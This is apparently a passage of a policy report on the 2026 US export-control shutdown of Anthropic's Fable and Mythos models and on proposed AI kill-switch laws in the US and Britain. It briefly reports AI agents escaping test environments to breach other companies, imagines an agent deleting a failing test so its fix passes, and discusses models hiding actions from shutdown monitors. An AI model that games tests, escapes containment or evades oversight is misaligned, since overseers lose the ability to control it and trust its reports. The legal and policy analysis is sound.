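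Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the problem on 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke to him the same day.

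The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. An official said the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to act before they ordered it to.

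The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5.21 pm Eastern time. A software developer, Simon Willison, was running a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. The script got its last answer just before 9.59 pm, and then an error message with instructions to switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. The shutdown took a little over four and a half hours.

### The legal trigger

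Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export control office, can use these notices to tell an individual company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. BIS had previously used such notices to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground is odd because the order also covered Canadians.

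It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. The rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable a question never receives the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

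The department could argue that access gives the technology away, because a rival can train its own model on the answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters by comparing access to compiled software. A skilled engineer can laboriously work out a compiled program's source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

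*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a better argument, that some answers could be controlled technology if they helped someone build or use hacking tools. This would justify controlling those answers, but not Fable's other uses, such as writing emails and summarising contracts. To ban all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

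Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible", though he wrote before the letter became public. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view fits the wording of the rules better.

### Why a ban on foreigners cut off Americans

US citizens and permanent residents could still lawfully use both models. The ban covered everyone else, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking it, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

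Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A student in Boston with an Indian passport may have an American phone number, bank card and internet connection, so the student's account looks like any American's. Checking every account holder's passport would not have been enough either. Many companies build Claude into their own software, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that an American firm's tools may pass on requests from foreign staff and contractors. To be sure of obeying the order that night, Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone.

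This was over-blocking, but not for the usual reason on networks. Spain's football blocks hit lawful shops because the shops shared IP addresses with pirate sites. Anthropic can close any single account, but it could not tell which accounts the order covered because it had never recorded the fact about customers that the order depended on.

A differently worded order would have done less damage. Anthropic could have blocked connections from abroad within hours, though some foreigners would have used VPNs to get around this. With a few weeks' notice, it could have checked the identities of at least its business customers. The order could also have targeted what the model did instead of who was using it. Fable already passed some risky requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could perhaps have sent all programming and security work there while it fixed the fault. That would have taken the new model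 away from programmers for a while, but not from most other users.

### The government's reasons

Two news agencies that saw the letter described its reasons differently. Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The Bloomberg report *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) says Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be right if Lutnick repeated the risk named in the regulation but gave no facts to support it. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details and that officials had described the bypass to it only verbally.

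Officials made their case elsewhere. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The administration had acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. If the officials were right, there was a good argument for acting the same day, because attackers might have used the bypass at any time and few people depended on a three-day-old model.

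Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, that nobody had reported any harm from it, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It also said that no developer can make a model impossible to trick, so the same standard would stop almost every new release. In Anthropic's later tests, all eight other models could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. The company had a large financial stake in the outcome, since investors had just valued it at $965 billion and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

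The government has not published its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When lawmakers asked who did such evaluations, he named CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the government needed an emergency order when the original safeguards were in place.

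Worries about who had access to Mythos explain the order's terms better than the bypass does. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, and Mythos 5 already lacked many of the safeguards that Amazon had got around. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes one worry about access. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that officials had approved. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

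Hostility toward Anthropic may have made officials less patient with the company, but it probably wasn't the whole reason for the June order. Some people suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company. But a week after the order Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026), and the administration soon pressured OpenAI too.

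### No end date and no hearing

The ban applied "until further notice", though Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence. It was unclear what Anthropic had to do to get the ban lifted. Sacks said that fixing the bypass would be enough, but the press reported in the first week that officials wanted safeguards that nobody could get around. Many security experts think no current model can have such safeguards.

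Few people had to approve the order. Kessler said that an "is informed" notice does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. So BIS needed less internal review to bar the whole world from using a model than it would need to license one foreign customer to use it again.

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In the letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked what evidence the department had, when it first warned Anthropic, and what would persuade it to restore access. They also asked whether it had skipped the consultation with other agencies and the public that the 2018 act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. They wanted an answer by 26 June, when both models had been offline for two weeks.

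Anthropic negotiated, but its customer Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June. Legion had been building Fable into its products and employed developers in Canada. It argued that no existing export control category covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, so Legion had to show that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the constitution. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge decided whether the order was lawful, and the department can rely on the same theory again.

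### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day at first. On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could choose who used it.

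Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on its own platforms the next day, and customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft regained access soon afterwards.

Fable was more restricted when it returned. The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Fable passes these to Opus 4.8. Some users also complained that Fable would not answer basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

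Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide computing power for government research. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* points out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for restoring them and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm represented Legion, so it is not neutral, but another dispute with the department would clearly be risky for Anthropic.

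The order affected other developers too. OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to government-approved partners, at the administration's request. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to let the government test models before release. But the scheme is not really voluntary, because Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the scheme.

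### Reactions abroad

Foreign governments had no part in the decision. A European Commission spokesperson said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Britain asked for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance" (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*).

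Al Carns, a British MP and former minister, said that researchers, companies and hospitals in Britain had been trying out the model when a foreign government switched it off. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". Bracy quotes both politicians in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called for Europe to build its own advanced models and the computing capacity to run them.

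The order's effects on the EU lasted for months. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos, but the order took that access away within days. The EU then had to negotiate with Washington as well as Anthropic. Its cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, more than two months after Lutnick lifted the controls, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

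Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and their AI safety institutes weakens the cooperation that governments would need in a shared crisis. This is a strong objection to the order's breadth, because the United States benefits when European defenders have good tools. Attackers who break into a European bank can also disrupt American ones.

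### What losing an AI service costs

Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports Legion's claim that every day without Fable was eroding its ability to survive. But Legion had had the model for only three days. Most customers could switch to Opus 4.8 the same evening, and Willison was soon using that older model to write code.

The suspension let researchers measure how much programmers had lost. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compares how often projects accepted, or merged, code from Fable users and from a control group. Fable had scored 80.0% on a demanding programming benchmark, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8, but the higher score did not lead to more finished work. The study found the same when users upgraded to newer models without any interruption. The evidence on the suspension is limited because people had only three days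 to get used to Fable before they lost it. The rush to Opus 4.8 may also have slowed that model down. And merged code does not measure what security teams lost, although finding flaws was what Fable did best.

An earlier case shows what can happen when people lose a service with fewer substitutes. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. It compared the change in Italy with the change in other European countries to cancel out anything that affected programmers everywhere. Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then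 recovered.

They also found that the use of tools to get around the block increased significantly, and suggest that finding and installing these tools was part of the disruption. Tools like these could not have restored Fable in June 2026.

Later work suggests the 50% figure is too high, or at least too simple. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky returned to the subject in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) and found that the effect depended on experience. Less experienced programmers at first produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while other measures, such as output per project, fell. The 2023 version of ChatGPT may have distracted beginners as much as it helped them. The researchers regard their estimates as a lower bound, because some Italians kept using ChatGPT through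 VPNs.

Workers may also keep some of what they learn from an AI system. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a call-centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which staff who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than before they had it.

These studies cover short interruptions, mostly of a single product, so they are poor evidence for what would happen if a government halted every advanced model at once. Programmers now rely on AI far more than Italians did in 2023, and in a full halt they could not fall back on another advanced model such as Opus 4.8.

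## Proposed laws for ordering AI systems shut down

The US Commerce Department used an export law in June 2026 because Congress had never passed a law on shutting down AI systems. Legislators in the United States and Britain have now proposed such laws. The American bill was still in committee in late November, and the British government prefers narrower powers of its own.

### Which companies the US bill covers

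Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It covers AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The act applies to companies that offer such a system to others, for example as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

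The revenue test may exclude new models. Claude Fable 5 was three days old when the June order arrived, so it had earned nothing the year before. If "such technology" means the individual model, the bill would not have applied to Fable in 2026. The sponsors probably meant a company's large AI systems taken together. The Department of Homeland Security could settle the question, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year. A later secretary could use the same power to extend the bill's coverage to much smaller firms.

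O'Grady (2026) objects in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an AI system is. That is true, but a company can at least check in advance whether it meets thresholds based on them.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version, but it could decide not to require any of them.

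### What would trigger an order

The secretary could give an order only after a "covered incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
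- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario.

The fourth category requires no harm, unlike the second, where the harm is severe. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix software that fails a test, and the agent deletes the test. The agent has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended, so the secretary could call this a loss of control. An order must be proportionate to the incident, and a court would presumably reject a full shutdown over a deleted test. But AI agents misbehave in small ways often enough that a secretary who wanted to act against a company could probably find an incident.

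The triggers are also too narrow for the case the sponsors cite. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June, and presents the bill as the answer. But none of the four categories covers the worry in June, which was that people could trick Fable into helping them hack. Nobody had reported any harm, and the model was doing what its users asked.

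Under the bill, the secretary could issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". This rules out orders based on speculation, but it could also mean waiting until a power grid has failed. Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would let the government act when a system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the bill mentions credible risk only in the part about what companies must be able to do.

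### Would the Hugging Face breach count?

On 21 July, two days before the sponsors introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu wrote on X that the bill was urgent and addressed a model that had "gone rogue" (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). But the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so the breach probably influenced the bill's timing more than its wording.

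The bill's wording is a problem because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI said the breach occurred during an internal evaluation that prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill also covers only systems that companies offer to others, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, and one of the models involved in the breach was unreleased.

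The government could argue that the test ended when the agent escaped. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's environment. OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still "other structured testing", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The government's argument fits the bill's purpose better, but the wording leaves a company plenty of room to dispute it.

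Some exclusion is reasonable because developers test models by trying to make them misbehave, and they would test less if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown. But the same definition decides what companies must report within 15 days, so a company could also claim that it need not report an escape from a test. Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their agents escaped test environments and breached other companies, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. Congress could close this gap by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

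### The order and the appeal

The homeland security secretary would act through the director of CISA, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and its operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. With the weights preserved, investigators could study what went wrong and the company could bring the model back.

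The secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline. Non-public information that companies submit is exempt from freedom of information requests.

A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, the maximum is about 15 times its daily revenue from the technology. Other violations, such as failing to maintain a way to shut the model down, could cost up to $2 million a day.

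The table applies the bill's appeal timetable to the dates of the June order, assuming the secretary could have issued that order under the bill.

| Step | Latest date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government issues the order | 12 June |
| Company asks the department to reconsider (48 hours) | 14 June |
| Department answers (five days) | 19 June |
| Government lifts the restrictions, as it actually did | 30 June |
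| Company petitions the D.C. Circuit (60 days from the order) | 11 August |

The company would have had the department's answer 11 days before the 18-day suspension ended. It could have moved faster by asking for reconsideration on the first evening, or by going straight to the D.C. Circuit, since the bill does not expressly require it to ask the department first. But asking for reconsideration does not pause the order, and the court has no deadline. Unless the judges granted an emergency stay, they would probably not have decided the case before the suspension ended.

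If the department does not answer within five days, its silence counts as a refusal, so officials have no reason to hurry. In India, by contrast, an order lapses unless officials confirm it within 24 hours.

Only the company can use this appeal route. A customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, would need other grounds to sue.

In late November the bill was with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, or he will have to reintroduce it. The bill may have a better chance then, because Democrats will control the House and have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post there.

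### The British amendments

Before the US government issued its June order, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment adding a shutdown power to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He worked on it with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, including Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru members.

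*"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), which the UK Parliament published, would allow regulations that let a minister shut down a data centre or an AI system that a data centre runs. The minister would not have this power until the regulations were made. To use it, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that it posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life.

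Unlike the American bill, the amendment would clearly cover people who use an AI system to attack others. It also would not require anyone to have died or lost money first. But it would cover an AI system only if a substantial number of people in Britain, or operators of essential services, can already use it, so a company training a dangerous model in secret would be outside the shutdown power. Sobel had told MPs in June that the power would also cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies* (2026).

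Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey the minister's orders, set up secure channels for receiving them, and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to do so would be an offence. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing this offence or was about to, the minister could have the premises closed or the systems turned off.

The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel or change the requirements, or to order compensation. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes this as a right to challenge a shutdown. But under the amendment, the right applies only to enforcement action, so an operator that obeyed the original direction would probably have to seek ordinary judicial review.

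Closing a data centre would have the same drawbacks as under Section 706, because other customers would lose service and the provider might run the AI system from somewhere else. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, warns that a domestic order may reach only the part of a service located in that country. To shut down a model hosted in the United States, a British minister would still depend on the provider or the US government.

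The government had not endorsed Sobel's amendment when Computer Weekly reported on it. The bill completed its Commons stages on 16 June, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Commons evidently did not add the power, because Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, was asking the Lords for something similar in September. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that he wanted a "democratically accountable" way to stop a runaway system, for use only as a last resort. Sobel meanwhile planned a separate bill to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

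The government proposed different powers in the *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), published by the UK Parliament on 4 September. These would let ministers tell organisations that provide essential services to stop using a supplier's product, or to disable it, if the product endangered national security. A minister could presumably use this power to make a British bank drop an AI model, even one that runs abroad. As with a CISA directive, other customers could keep using it. Ministers would have to find the direction necessary and proportionate, and normally publish a notice of it, though they could keep it secret on national security grounds.

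On 19 October the government tabled another amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent new ones, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Later regulations will set out the details. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises the amendment for giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Inspections might help the government spot a dangerous model earlier, but they would not shut it down.

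### Could attackers use the off switch?

Supporters of the American bill argue that nobody should have to take a company's word that it can stop its own model. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law currently guarantees that companies can. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network expects the requirement to help the industry, because customers will trust AI with more important work if they know someone can stop it. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, though the respondents probably weren't thinking about who would give the order or how long it would last.

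O'Grady, the bill's most detailed critic, argues that a compulsory shutdown mechanism is itself a weakness that attackers will try to exploit. O'Grady compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the National Security Agency developed in 1993. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. O'Grady concedes that the comparison is imperfect because the chip endangered people's secrets, whereas an AI off switch endangers the service. But if banks and water systems come to depend on a model, an attacker who could switch it off could disrupt all of them at once.

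Supporters do not appear to have answered this directly, but they could reasonably reply that the provider of a hosted model can already switch it off, as Anthropic did in under five hours, so an attacker with enough control of the provider's systems probably could too. Under the American bill, the company's staff would carry out the order, so the government would have no switch of its own. The risk would grow if the department's rules required a faster, more automatic mechanism.

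The objection is stronger against Sobel's amendment because it requires new equipment in data centres and a direct channel from the minister. An attacker who could imitate the minister might be able to shut down a data centre. A genuine message can also be mistaken, as was the police request that led O2 to close its network in London in 2005. The exercises that Sobel proposes could reduce these dangers if they included false and unauthorised orders as well as valid ones.

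O'Grady also warns that foreign governments will avoid American AI if its makers must keep an off switch ready. They already have cause to worry, because the June order cut off their access without any such law. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supports emergency powers for UK ministers but told ITPro that Britain's dependence on foreign technology gives other countries "an effective kill switch" too. He proposes that Britain buy from British firms, which would benefit Civo.

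The switch also might not work against the systems that worry people most. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that no single button can turn off a powerful AI system, because it runs on many computers, and that researchers don't know whether people could stop one designed to evade them. If a model had copied itself to machines elsewhere, the copies would keep running even if its developer fully complied with an order. This is a reason to act early, but the American bill makes that difficult by requiring an incident first.

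### How the proposals compare with older powers

| Power | Trigger | Breadth | Time limit | Publicity | Review | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 706 | War or threat of war for wire; other emergencies too for radio | Single stations up to whole networks | Wire: six months after the threat ends; radio: none | Proclamation | No special route | No conditions |
| 2010 US bill | Actual, attempted or likely disruption of critical infrastructure | Listed critical systems | 30 days, renewable up to 120 or 150 without Congress | Notice to Congress and companies | None specified for emergency orders | Automatic unless renewed |
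| India's 2024 rules | Public emergency or public safety | Any area and service named in the order | 15 days, but officials can issue another order | Government must publish the order | Committee of officials within five days | Automatic when the order ends |
| CISA emergency directives | Known or reasonably suspected threat to an agency's systems | Civilian agencies' systems | Shortest time practicable | CISA normally publishes them | No special route | Usually after listed repairs |
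| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | One company's AI system, or some of its users | None | Notice to users, report to Congress | Department, then D.C. Circuit | No conditions |
| Sobel's amendment | AI contributes to a compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | An AI system or a whole data centre | None | Report to Parliament within seven days | High Court, for enforcement action | Data centres must report and fix the cause first |

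The AI Kill Switch Act would fix several faults in the older American powers. It would give companies a route to federal court, which the 2010 bill did not provide for emergency orders. It would also require companies to be able to suspend individual accounts, so the secretary could often stop a few dangerous users without cutting off everyone else. That would not have helped in June, when Anthropic did not know which customers were foreign, so the secretary would still need to write orders that a company can carry out precisely. Companies would tell users about an order, whereas many Indian states fail to publish theirs.

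The act is much weaker on how an order ends. Like the June order, an order under the act could last indefinitely, with no test that a repaired model could pass to have the order lifted. The sponsors could have borrowed the time limit from the 2010 bill and the conditions for reconnecting from CISA's own directives.

Sobel's amendment handles restoration better, because an operator would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. But the minister's direction has no time limit, and the amendment does not require anyone to let the data centre reopen once the operator has met the conditions. The seven-day report to Parliament improves on section 132 of the Communications Act, which requires no report. The compulsory exercises could reveal faults like those of 2005 before an emergency does.

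The American bill also repeats the main mistake of the 2010 bill, which would have added a limited power while leaving Section 706 in force. H.R. 9917 does not amend the export law that the Commerce Department used in June, so the government could avoid the new triggers or the appeal route by sending another export control letter.
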